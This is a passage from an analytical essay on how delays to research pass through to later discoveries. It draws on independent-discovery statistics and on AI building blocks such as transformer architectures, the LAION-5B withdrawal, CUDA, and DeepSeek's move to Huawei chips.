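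Another reader objected that outside forces have rarely halted a technology, and that this rarity is little evidence of what happens after a halt. This seems right to me. Heninger looked at hundreds of graphs, but only a few showed a technology that something outside had stopped. If four technologies were halted and one later grew unusually fast, the relevant figure is one in four, however many other graphs he checked.

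The same reader suggested warships as a better example. A 1922 treaty signed in Washington limited battleship construction, and after it lapsed the United States built a huge fleet, including many aircraft carriers that benefited from years of progress in aircraft. Heninger found that the available figures seemed to show catch-up in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in other major navies. A naval history blogger then persuaded him that the figures were too unreliable to use. The blogger also argued that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without a treaty. Countries at war spend far more on their navies, so it would be hard to tell catch-up from extra spending here even with perfect data.

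Slow-moving technologies are also a poor guide to fast ones. By the earlier formula for outside effort, a five-year halt delays a milestone due ten years after the halt begins by more than three years if effort grows by 5% a year, but by only about two weeks if effort doubles every year. The formula predicts no visible catch-up in a slow-growing industry, so finding none there is weak evidence about a field such as AI, where the supply of compute has grown far faster.

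Heninger was also mainly looking for a return to the old trend, which would mean a ratio near 0. A technology that recovered one year of a three-year halt would have a ratio of about 0.7, and the recovery might not stand out from ordinary variation on a graph. His search is fair evidence that fields don't normally regain everything they lose, but much weaker evidence about whether they regain some of it.

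### Fewer papers or later milestones?

The studies of genes, mice and stem cells mostly measure how much follow-on research people did. Calculating a pass-through ratio requires knowing when someone reached a milestone, which is only loosely related to the amount of research.

Suppose researchers would normally publish 100 papers on a gene in a year, and a restriction postpones 30 of them until the following year. A company needs one particular paper of the 100 to develop a diagnostic test. The test is on time if that paper is among the 70 that still appear and a year late if it is among the 30 postponed, although the year's output falls by 30% in both cases. If every paper is equally likely to be postponed, the average delay is 30% of a year, or about three and a half months.

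The delay also depends on how many results the company needs. If each result independently has a 30% chance of coming a year late, the expected delay to the test is as follows.

| What the test needs | Chance of a delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One particular result | 30% | 3.6 months |
| All of three particular results | 66% | 7.9 months |
| Any one of three results | 3% | 10 days |

So a 30% loss in the amount of research can mean a delay of ten days or of eight months. None of these delays exceeds one year, for the same reason that a delay cannot grow along a chain of projects if each project takes no longer than before. But some of the missing papers might never appear, and a test that needed one of them could be delayed much longer.

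The exception is the comparison between Celera genes that became public in 2002 and in 2003. Williams could measure how many years apart the same kind of knowledge appeared for the two groups. But that knowledge was a link between a gene and a trait, not a treatment or a test. Most such links never lead to a product, and the products that do result may take so long to develop that a year's delay no longer affects when they arrive.

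The interruptions described here are also probably more harmful than average, because economists look for episodes that seem likely to have had an effect. If a broken machine closes a laboratory for three months and its results still come out on time, nobody writes a paper about it. The finding that gene patents made little difference is an exception, but gene patents were already so controversial that a case about them had reached the US Supreme Court. A study of them was bound to attract attention even if it found no effect.

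Some serious losses are just as hard to see. If a restriction stops a young researcher from trying an unusual idea and nobody else thinks of it, there is no late paper to count. Heninger's method leaves out technologies that never recovered from a ban, because a graph with no growth after the pause cannot show whether growth would have been fast or slow. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the citation method used for stem cells misses research in completely new directions. If the limits pushed some scientists towards a new way of obtaining such cells, the study might therefore count their work as lost.

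## If one team is late, how soon does another make the same discovery?

A delay to one team matters less if another team soon makes the same discovery. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed plans for a telephone at the US patent office a few hours apart on 14 February 1876. If Bell had been a year late, the public might have lost very little. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace independently worked out evolution by natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently developed calculus.

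In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases of parallel discovery. They thought further research could extend it "considerably", according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260. He noted that writers had repeatedly and independently described parallel discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century. According to Laws (2013), in *Who Invented the Transistor?*, Merton regarded parallel discovery as the norm.

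A list cannot show whether he was right, however long it is. You can't work out the chance of winning the lottery from a list of 150 winners, because it leaves out the people who bought a ticket and lost. To get a rate, researchers have to start from all the discoveries in some field, or a fair sample of them, and count how many had a second discoverer.

### How often do rivals overlap?

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* brings together several attempts to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But a career includes many projects, and only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current one. If the respondents were halfway through their projects on average,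 the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%.

The best data come from structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Journals require scientists to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that keeps it secret until the paper comes out. If two teams deposit the same protein before either result is public, neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. About 5% of the projects were in a race, and for 2.9% of the projects, a rival's structure came out first.

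That figure covers only teams that had finished their work when the rival's result appeared. Hill and Stein also found 1,778 teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet deposited a structure, compared with 979 finished teams for which they had the same information. Including the unfinished teams would nearly triple the rate, but would still leave out teams that gave up when they saw the winner's paper and never deposited anything.

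Another group of researchers looked for technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers adopted. In 197 of 3,488 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the same term in the same year. Some of those papers may have had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is plausible here too.

Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a case called an interference to decide between them. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one was a true parallel invention, that is only 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed over a similar period. But an inventor who learns that a rival has already filed may never apply, so the count may miss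 some parallel inventions.

Clancy also estimates how often people later reinvent a patented invention. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners cited about 14% as a reason to reject a later application for lack of novelty. He estimates that at most 57% of such rejections were serious enough to block the application. So at most about 8% of patents were reinvented over a decade, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this number. It may include people who copied an invention and hoped the examiner wouldn't notice, and it leaves out people who searched the records, found the patent and stopped.

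### From a rate to a waiting time

Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2% to 3% chance that another team publishes the result in that time. If the first team drops the idea and the yearly chance stays the same, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. So by Clancy's estimate, an ordinary abandoned idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished after two decades. If the same 2% to 3% is spread over a two-year project, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years rises to between 74% and 82%. For an important idea with a 10% yearly chance of publication by another team, it falls to 12%.

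Clancy points out that the yearly chance could rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around the gap, or fall as they move on to other subjects.

His calculation is about a team that gives up for good. A team that is only late will finish eventually, so the downstream wait ends when either that team or a rival gets there. If rivals have a chance *p* of succeeding each year and the team is *δ* years late, the average delay to the discovery is

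(1 − (1 − *p*)^*δ*) / (−ln(1 − *p*))

The table gives this delay in years.

| Rivals' chance per year | Team 1 year late | Team 5 years late | Team 10 years late | Team 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.99 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 15.7 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For a ten-year delay, the pass-through ratio is 0.88 in the first row, 0.62 in the second and 0.14 in the third. For a one-year delay, a 10% chance of a rival making the discovery only lowers the ratio to 0.95. Rivals protect downstream users mainly against long delays, unless one is already close to finishing.

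In the protein data, teams that had already deposited their structure when the winner's came out released their own 0.36 years later on average, or a little over four months. In one race, the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's was released in June and Leiden's in August. If Irvine had been a year late, the structure would have appeared two months late, or about 0.17 times Irvine's own delay.

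Teams that had data but no finished structure took much longer, 2.13 years on average. Both averages are imperfect measures of the wait. The database publishes any deposit after a year, which keeps the first average low. The unfinished teams knew they had lost, and many added more proteins or experiments to make their papers worth publishing, which raised the second. But Hill and Stein also found that these teams were more likely to use an existing structure as a template for their own. The winner's result may therefore have sped them up, which could not have happened if the winner had been late.

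### Why famous inventions have more inventors

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, a post on his blog Construction Physics, reports far higher rates. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and checked whether more than one person had worked on each. He counted rivals of three kinds:

- people who described the same idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked;
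- people who made a serious attempt to build it;
- people who succeeded or nearly did.

He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 inventions, or 55% of those he studied. For 72 inventions, or 38% of the total, at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The overall share changed little between 1800 and 1970, and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

Potter suspects that his rate is higher than Clancy's because his list contains only very important inventions. For example, lamps that set off explosions in mines were a well-known danger, so many people tried to design a safe one, and they all had much the same materials to work with. Problems that hardly anyone cares about attract few inventors.

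The protein data support this. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts known before scientists started, such as the number of existing papers on the protein. Structures in the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those in the 10th. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In a sample Hill and Stein built around papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, the chance of losing a late race was 8.1% instead of 2.9%.

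A 60% increase would raise 3% to only about 5%, far below 38%. Potter's inventions are much more exceptional than a protein in the 90th percentile, so they may have attracted many more rivals. But part of the difference probably comes from the length of time each method covers, so the figures conflict less than they seem to. The protein figure counts rivals who finished within months of each other, whereas Potter's count includes efforts decades apart. If the chance of a second inventor were a steady 2.5% per year, 38% of inventions would have one within 19 years, and 53% within 30.

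For the same reason, some of the parallel efforts on the list would have been little use as backups. According to Physics Today, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a solid-state amplifier in 1926, more than two decades before others rediscovered the idea and made it practical. Potter counts this as a parallel invention of the transistor, but he thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time. Lilienfeld's patent would therefore not have provided a working transistor if Bell Labs had been five years late.

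A team in Paris may have invented the transistor independently of Bell Labs. IEEE Spectrum's *How Europe Missed the Transistor* (2005) recounts that the team built a device almost identical to the Bell Labs one. Alan Holden, a Bell Labs researcher who went to see it in May 1949, wrote that it "would be hard to unravel" whether the French had developed it independently. Independence matters because a delay to the original also delays any copy. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently started on his process for vulcanising rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so a delay to Goodyear would have delayed Hancock too. Potter tried to leave out such cases but often had to rely on judgement to identify them.

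Sometimes two teams independently made the same invention at nearly the same time. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran their first jet engine in 1937. A team in Berlin invented the electron microscope in 1931, and Reinhold Rüdenberg invented it separately in 1932. In cases like these, even if the first inventor had been delayed for a long time, the invention would probably have arrived no more than about a year later.

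In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley makes the stronger claim that almost all significant new technologies come from two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support a claim that strong, since for most of the inventions he counted, he found only one effort that succeeded or came close.

### One late team, or all of them

Suppose five teams are trying to make the same discovery, and each has a 10% chance of success per year. On average, a single team would take ten years, and all five together would take two. If one team closes permanently, the other four would take 2.5 years, so the discovery would come six months late. If instead a shortage of a chemical halves every team's chance, the average wait would become four years, and the discovery would come two years late.

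These figures assume that each team makes the discovery at a steady average rate, so the teams' rates can be added. If *n* teams each work at rate *r*, the average wait is 1/(*nr*). The wait depends only on the total rate, so cutting all five teams' rates by a fifth would lengthen it as much as losing one team. Parallel teams limit the delay from an accident at one laboratory, which removes only that laboratory's share of the total, but they don't protect against a problem that reduces every team's chances.

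Losing one team also matters less when there are more teams. With two teams, losing one doubles the average wait from five years to ten. With ten teams, losing one increases the wait from 12 months to just over 13.

A one-off delay follows the same pattern. The table shows how much later the discovery comes, on average, if some of the five teams pause for one year.

| Teams that stop for a year | Average delay in months |
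|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 12.0 |

The pass-through ratio is about 0.16 when one team stops and 1 when all five do. The one-team ratio is low mainly because the team that stops would probably not have been the first to succeed. If that team was about to succeed, a one-year stop would delay the discovery by almost ten months on average, because the other four might still be years away. A close rival, like Leiden in the enzyme race, would shorten that delay considerably.

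Teams may react to each other, though the example assumes they don't. The most promising protein structures were finished more than two months sooner than the least promising ones, and Hill and Stein attribute this to competition. In a survey experiment, scientists who believed that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. If one team closes and its rivals find out, the rivals may take more time. The discovery would then come a little later than in the example, though perhaps it would be more reliable.

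The teams may also be less independent than they look. If five laboratories buy the same machine from one supplier, as AI developers often do with chips, a problem at that supplier can delay all five.

### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War provides a test of how quickly separate research communities make the same discoveries. Soviet and American mathematicians had limited contact for decades, until the Soviet Union collapsed and Soviet results suddenly reached the Americans. If rediscovery were quick, the Americans would have found little new in them.

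At Clancy's rates, American mathematicians would have found many Soviet results that were new to them. Suppose Soviet mathematicians had produced results at a steady pace through 40 years of complete isolation. If Americans had a 2% to 3% chance each year of matching any given result, they would have matched only 31% to 42% of them by the end. With a 10% yearly chance, they would have matched 77%.

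In a 2012 study that Clancy discusses, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran described how Soviet and American mathematics differed. Andrey Kolmogorov developed important results in probability from the 1930s on and gathered a group of gifted students in Moscow. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert and started the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less work in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. The two sides had drifted towards different questions, as scientists did when the First World War separated them.

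Borjas and Doran also quote Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the barriers came down, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply around this time, so Diaconis was probably not the only one to find something useful.

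However, the new ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics. The total number of papers and citations changed little. In a later review of their work, Borjas and Doran report little evidence that mathematicians already in the United States became more productive, even though this was the country's largest sudden influx of scientists and ideas since the Second World War. But productivity is a poor measure of how much Americans had been missing, because the newcomers also competed with them for jobs and journal space. A mathematician could learn a lot from Soviet work and still publish less.

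Clancy notes two other explanations for the small effect. The most important Soviet results may have crossed the Iron Curtain all along, or Americans may have found them independently. To tell which, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart. The dates of the counterparts would also show how much later the American discoveries came.

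### Ideas that nobody was looking for

Clancy concludes that if researchers can see that an idea will be important, there is a good chance that several of them will find it. He is more worried about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people work on them, so if one scientist gives up, another may not try for a very long time. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 0.1%, there is a 98% chance that nobody will rediscover the idea within twenty years.

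Some building blocks are of this kind, because people find most of the uses for a method or a material after it exists. Lemley adds that inventions with only one inventor often come from an experiment that went wrong and produced something useful by accident. Rival teams can't race towards a result that nobody expects. Delaying the one team that is about to stumble on such a discovery has the same effect as a common delay.

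Potter offers a partial reply. His list includes inventions that people wanted at the time, such as the miner's safety lamp, and others whose importance they recognised only later, such as electrical induction. A high share of the whole list had parallel efforts, so he thinks the danger may be small. But he calls this weak evidence because he did not separate the two groups and compare their rates. Sorting the inventions would be difficult because historians don't always know what inventors expected.

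The list also contains only inventions that somebody made, and sorting would not fix that. Suppose there were 100 potential discoveries whose importance nobody could foresee. Several people were on the right track for 40 of them, and all 40 were made. Each of the other 60 had only one possible discoverer, and half of those people gave up. A historian would find 70 discoveries, 40 of them with parallel efforts, and would put the rate of parallel efforts at 57%. The true rate was 40%, but the historian's count would leave out the 30 discoveries that were never made.

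## Which building blocks does AI research share, and can they be replaced?

Parallel teams are poor backups for one another if they all depend on the same building block. Most AI developers use the same architecture, train on the same public web pages, write programs with the same few tools, and buy chips from the same main supplier. The harm from losing any of these depends on how many developers use it, what could replace it, and how long a switch takes.

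A developer with an equally good substitute is delayed by at most the time it takes to switch, however long the shortage lasts. If the substitute is worse, the developer may finish on time with a weaker model, and that loss won't show up as a delay.

### The transformer and its rivals

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in information from the relevant ones. In "Maria lost her keys, so she rang a locksmith", attention can connect "she" to "Maria". After the last layer, a language model predicts the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

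Attention takes much more computation for long texts because the network compares tokens in pairs. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of pairs from about one million to about four million.

State-space models avoid this extra computation. The best known, Mamba, reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so a text twice as long takes only twice as much computation. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, and the model may lose a phone number from fifty pages earlier. Hybrid models therefore combine state-space layers with some attention layers.

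According to *CLASP* (2026), large hybrids such as Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron match or beat pure transformers on standard tests and cost considerably less to train and run. Hybrids used to do worse at deep reasoning, but the recent Nemotron-3 models are among the best at difficult multi-step tasks. However, an attacker can write text that corrupts a hybrid's running summary, a weakness that pure transformers don't have.

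Switching may not require training a new model from scratch. *Priming* (2026) builds hybrids from pretrained transformers, and the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several other conversion methods. These methods should make switching faster, though developers still have to test the new model and adapt the software that runs it.

Hybrids are therefore a good substitute for a pure transformer, but they also use attention, so nobody could have built them without discovering attention first. Nobody can withdraw a design that thousands of engineers already know, so a delay could now affect only whatever architecture comes next. The best evidence of how much that delay would matter is how much the transformer improved on its predecessor.

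### What would a missing architecture cost?

Before 2017, developers of language models mostly used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute the transformer and other changes since 2012 have saved. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that by 2023 developers needed about 22,000 times less compute than in 2012 to train a model to a given level of performance.

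If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. Gundlach and colleagues allowed this gain to vary with the amount of compute, whereas earlier work had usually treated it as a single number. They used three approaches:

- They changed individual parts of a small transformer, such as the method for marking the order of words, and measured how much compute each version needed. Most improvements gave a gain of less than 2.
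- They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, fitted a curve to each group and extended the curves to the compute budgets of 2023.
- They calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. OpenAI researchers had recommended in 2020 that most extra compute go into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that size and text should grow equally.

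The improvements overlapped. In small models, multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold total gain over the LSTM, but the researchers measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they combined the changes.

At 2023 budgets, the researchers estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla change 3.7, and everything else together 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88% of the total. The gains from these two also depend on scale, whereas the smaller improvements they tested save about the same proportion of compute in large and small models.

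Lacking an architecture therefore matters little while compute is scarce, and more as compute grows. The last column of the table converts the transformer's gain into the number of years that developers' compute budgets would have to grow to make up for having only LSTMs. This assumes that budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Scale of the comparison | Extra compute an LSTM needs | Years of budget growth |
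|---|---|---|
| Small experiment, lower performance | 7.9 times | 1.5 |
| Small experiment, higher performance | 29 times | 2.4 |
| Budgets of 2017, extrapolated | 77 times | 3.1 |
| Budgets of 2023, extrapolated | 352 times | 4.2 |

The last row uses an early transformer recipe, so a modern one would show a larger gap.

The gap grows only because the architecture is still missing, not because the delay compounds. If the transformer had appeared in 2019 instead of 2017, and compute budgets had grown as before, developers could have trained transformers on the larger machines of 2019 immediately and closed much of the gap. The unused compute would have been an overhang. Work that required experience with large transformers, such as the Chinchilla study, would still have been late. And if investors paid for bigger machines because transformers worked so well, the machines of 2019 would also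 have been smaller, and the pass-through ratio would have been closer to 1.

The exact numbers are very uncertain, partly because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves by up to 25% in either direction from the measured value. If the curves still match the experiments at the small end, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. Under a looser assumption, it ranges from 17 to over 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these cases. But LSTMs have been tuned far less than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

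The dependence on scale also makes a replacement harder to find. A laboratory with little compute might test the successor to the transformer, see a small gain or even a loss, and drop it. Only a few companies can afford the large experiment that would show its value, so the number of people who could discover this building block is smaller than the number of AI researchers.

### Web data and the LAION case

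Developers train most language models partly on public web pages. The non-profit Common Crawl copies billions of these pages and gives the copies away, and other groups filter them into datasets. Large companies also run their own crawlers and buy data, so they depend on Common Crawl less than universities and small firms do.

Switching from one filtered web dataset to another may be only a small setback. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison by Li and colleagues in which the compute a model needed differed by no more than a factor of three across most older web datasets. At the growth rate in the table, budgets grow by that much in about nine months. A newer dataset did better, with a claimed tenfold gain. But many of these datasets come from the same crawls, so they can replace one another only while the crawls remain available.

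One widely used dataset, LAION-5B, became unavailable for a time. LAION, a non-profit that publishes data for AI research, had built it as a list of more than 5.85 billion links to web images with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset offline and announced a safety review (LAION, 2023). On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024).

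The dataset was unavailable from its publisher, LAION, for about eight months. According to The Decoder, LAION removed 2,236 links, and the new version has 5.5 billion image-text pairs.

Nobody showed, or even prominently reported, that the withdrawal delayed a model. Developers who had already trained their models did not need the dataset again. Others had copies, though after the Stanford report they had good reason not to use them. A new project could also use DataComp, which other researchers had released in April 2023 with 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl. A student who had neither a copy nor the time to adapt to another dataset might have lost the full eight months, but nobody seems to have counted such cases.

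The models listed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, can't show when researchers resumed work. One page for the cleaned data lists models "trained or fine-tuned" on it, but some of them date from October 2023, before the cleaned version existed.

Existing models also stayed available after the dataset was withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion remained easily available until the week of the dataset's re-release, when Runway removed it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted developers to withdraw such models too. Withdrawing an input does little to stop downstream work once people have used it.

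### PyTorch, CUDA and the Hugging Face hub

An AI researcher typically describes a network in PyTorch, a free library that Meta created. PyTorch passes the calculations to lower-level software that controls the chip. On Nvidia's chips, that software is CUDA, which Nvidia owns. When the model is finished, the researcher may publish it on the Hugging Face hub, where other developers can download it.

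PyTorch is probably the easiest of the three to keep using if its maintainers stop working on it. Its code is open, so anyone with a copy can continue to use it. Google's JAX is an established alternative, though moving a large project to it means rewriting and retesting much of the code. If work on PyTorch stopped for six months, researchers would miss six months of improvements but could continue most of their work.

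The hub stores files that other people can copy. When Runway removed the old Stable Diffusion model, programs that fetched it from its usual address stopped working, but other users had kept copies and published them again. Switching to another copy of a popular model may take only hours or days, but the hub might be the only source for a little-known one.

CUDA is much harder to replace. Engineers have spent many years writing and tuning code for it, and other companies' chips can't run that code directly. AMD, Google and Huawei each have their own software for their own chips. PyTorch can hide some of the differences, but developers of the largest models also write code for particular chips to make training faster. An engineer may therefore get a small model running on another chip within a day but still need months to make a large training run fast and reliable.

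None of these tools has been unavailable to the whole field long enough to measure the effect on later models. DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips comes closest to a test of losing CUDA, but DeepSeek changed the chips as well as the software.

### Chips

Most leading AI models run on Nvidia's chips. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make alternatives. Two interruptions show how much the harm from losing a chip depends on what replaces it.

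In August 2024 The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Nvidia's new Blackwell chips by three months or more, which could affect Meta, Google and Microsoft (relayed in Wong, 2024, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*). Data Center Dynamics added that companies usually need another three months to get a large cluster of chips working, so they could not open new Blackwell data centres in early 2025 as planned. Companies would have needed those extra months anyway, so they don't add to the delay.

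Then the first racks of Blackwell chips reportedly overheated and had faulty connections. Some customers waited for a revised version, while others considered buying older chips. TrendForce relays a report that OpenAI asked Microsoft for the previous generation, Hopper, at a site in Phoenix where Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips.

The reports show that chips were late and orders changed, but not that an AI model was late. If OpenAI trained a model on Hopper chips instead, the model may have come out on time but with less training, or at a higher cost. The loss would then appear in the model's performance, and comparing release dates would not reveal it.

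DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 reasoning model in January 2025, had a much harder time switching. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises a Financial Times report from that August. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, but its engineers could not complete a successful training run for the next model, R2, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and delayed R2's launch, which had been planned for May.

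Reports of this delay give more than one cause. Two months earlier, TechNode (2025) had relayed a different account, in which the cause was American export limits on Nvidia's H20 chip. Sources in that account also said that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance. All three explanations could be partly true, since a weak model might need more training, which would require more chips.

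DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, almost a year after the reported date for R2. V4 was a different and probably more ambitious model, so that gap doesn't measure the delay. According to The Edge Singapore's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state television claimed that V4 was late because DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend chips. The account presented the delay as a deliberate investment in Chinese technology, a description that would suit the government.

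It isn't clear how much of its V4 model DeepSeek trained on Huawei chips. Huawei claimed that its chips were used for some of the training, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. Other reports alleged that DeepSeek had used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched, according to Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*.

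DeepSeek itself acknowledged a different shortage. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the company warned it could handle only limited use of V4 until Huawei shipped more of its newest systems in the second half of 2026. Some users might therefore have to wait, even though the model had been released.

Running a finished model on new chips is much easier than training one on them. Within hours of V4's release, Huawei announced that its newest chips could run it. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei chips had also helped to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. In November, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) described a plan to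 train the next model on Huawei chips, and *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) puts this in 2027. If DeepSeek succeeds, the full switch will have taken about two years from its first reported attempt.

Another Chinese company, the voice-recognition software maker iFlytek, got further because it started under more pressure. The United States has barred it from buying advanced American chips since 2019. According to Jiang's *Tech war*, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, estimated that using Chinese chips adds three months to developing a model. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at first trained models only 25% as efficiently as Nvidia's A800, but its efficiency later rose to 73%. At 25%, a company needs four times as many chips to finish in the same time, and at 73% it needs about 1.4 times as many.

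According to The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025), iFlytek claimed that a model trained entirely on Huawei technology matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 overall. If the claim is right, the substitute works, but each model takes three months longer. A company that finishes each model before starting the next would be three months late with the first, six with the second and nine with the third. This slowdown lasts, and shrinks only as the chips and their software improve.

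Switching to a different main chip does little to avoid the memory shortage of 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Nvidia, AMD and Google all need this memory, so a developer who leaves Nvidia for one of the others still depends on the same scarce part. New memory factories take years to build. A shortage like this can slow every developer at once, but no delay to an AI model has been firmly traced to this one.

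### Does sharing make the field fragile?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, described a trend it called homogenization. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. At the time, almost all of the best language systems were adapted from a few such models, including Google's BERT, so a flaw in BERT could carry over to hundreds of products.

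The same concern applies to delays, because a fault in a shared part can hold up every developer at once.

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gives a reason why a shared part may be hard to replace. She argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives, and that an idea without suitable hardware can be delayed for decades. Researchers had the main ideas behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips made for video games.

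The transformer also benefited from suiting the available hardware. An LSTM must process a text's tokens one after another, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Chip makers have since designed their products with transformers in mind. A rival architecture may now need new software, or even new chips, before anyone can test it fairly. Counting the substitutes for each building block separately therefore makes the field look more flexible than it is.

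But sharing also makes some repairs faster. Bommasani and colleagues noted that an improvement to a foundation model can benefit everything built on it. Google published BERT in October 2018, sixteen months after the transformer paper, and within about three years most language research had moved to transformers. If every laboratory had used its own incompatible tools, each would have had to rebuild the transformer.

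The LAION repair worked in a similar way. The Decoder explains that anyone with an older dataset derived from LAION-5B could compare it with the cleaned list and delete the matching entries. LAION and its partners had already done the difficult checking, so nobody else had to repeat it.

Suppose 50 laboratories lose a software component that each would need four months to replace. If one laboratory writes a shared replacement in four months and the others need two weeks to install it, the field saves most of the work, but the others resume work two weeks later than if they had written their own. Sharing shortens the delay only if the laboratories pool their engineers and finish sooner, or if many of them could not have written a replacement at all. The second case is common among universities and small companies, which can install a new version of PyTorch but could not write one.

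Sharing helps least when the replacement is a physical product. Thousands of people can download a program the day an engineer corrects it, but a corrected chip still has to be manufactured, and each customer has to wait for its own order.

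## How quickly do AI developers arrive at one another's advances?

AI developers who use the same architecture and buy the same chips often reach similar results within months of one another. But a company that matches a leader after four months may have copied it quickly, in which case a delay to the leader would have delayed the follower too. Short gaps between developers therefore don't by themselves show that if one were late, another would soon make the same advance.

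### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek does this, as does Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private.

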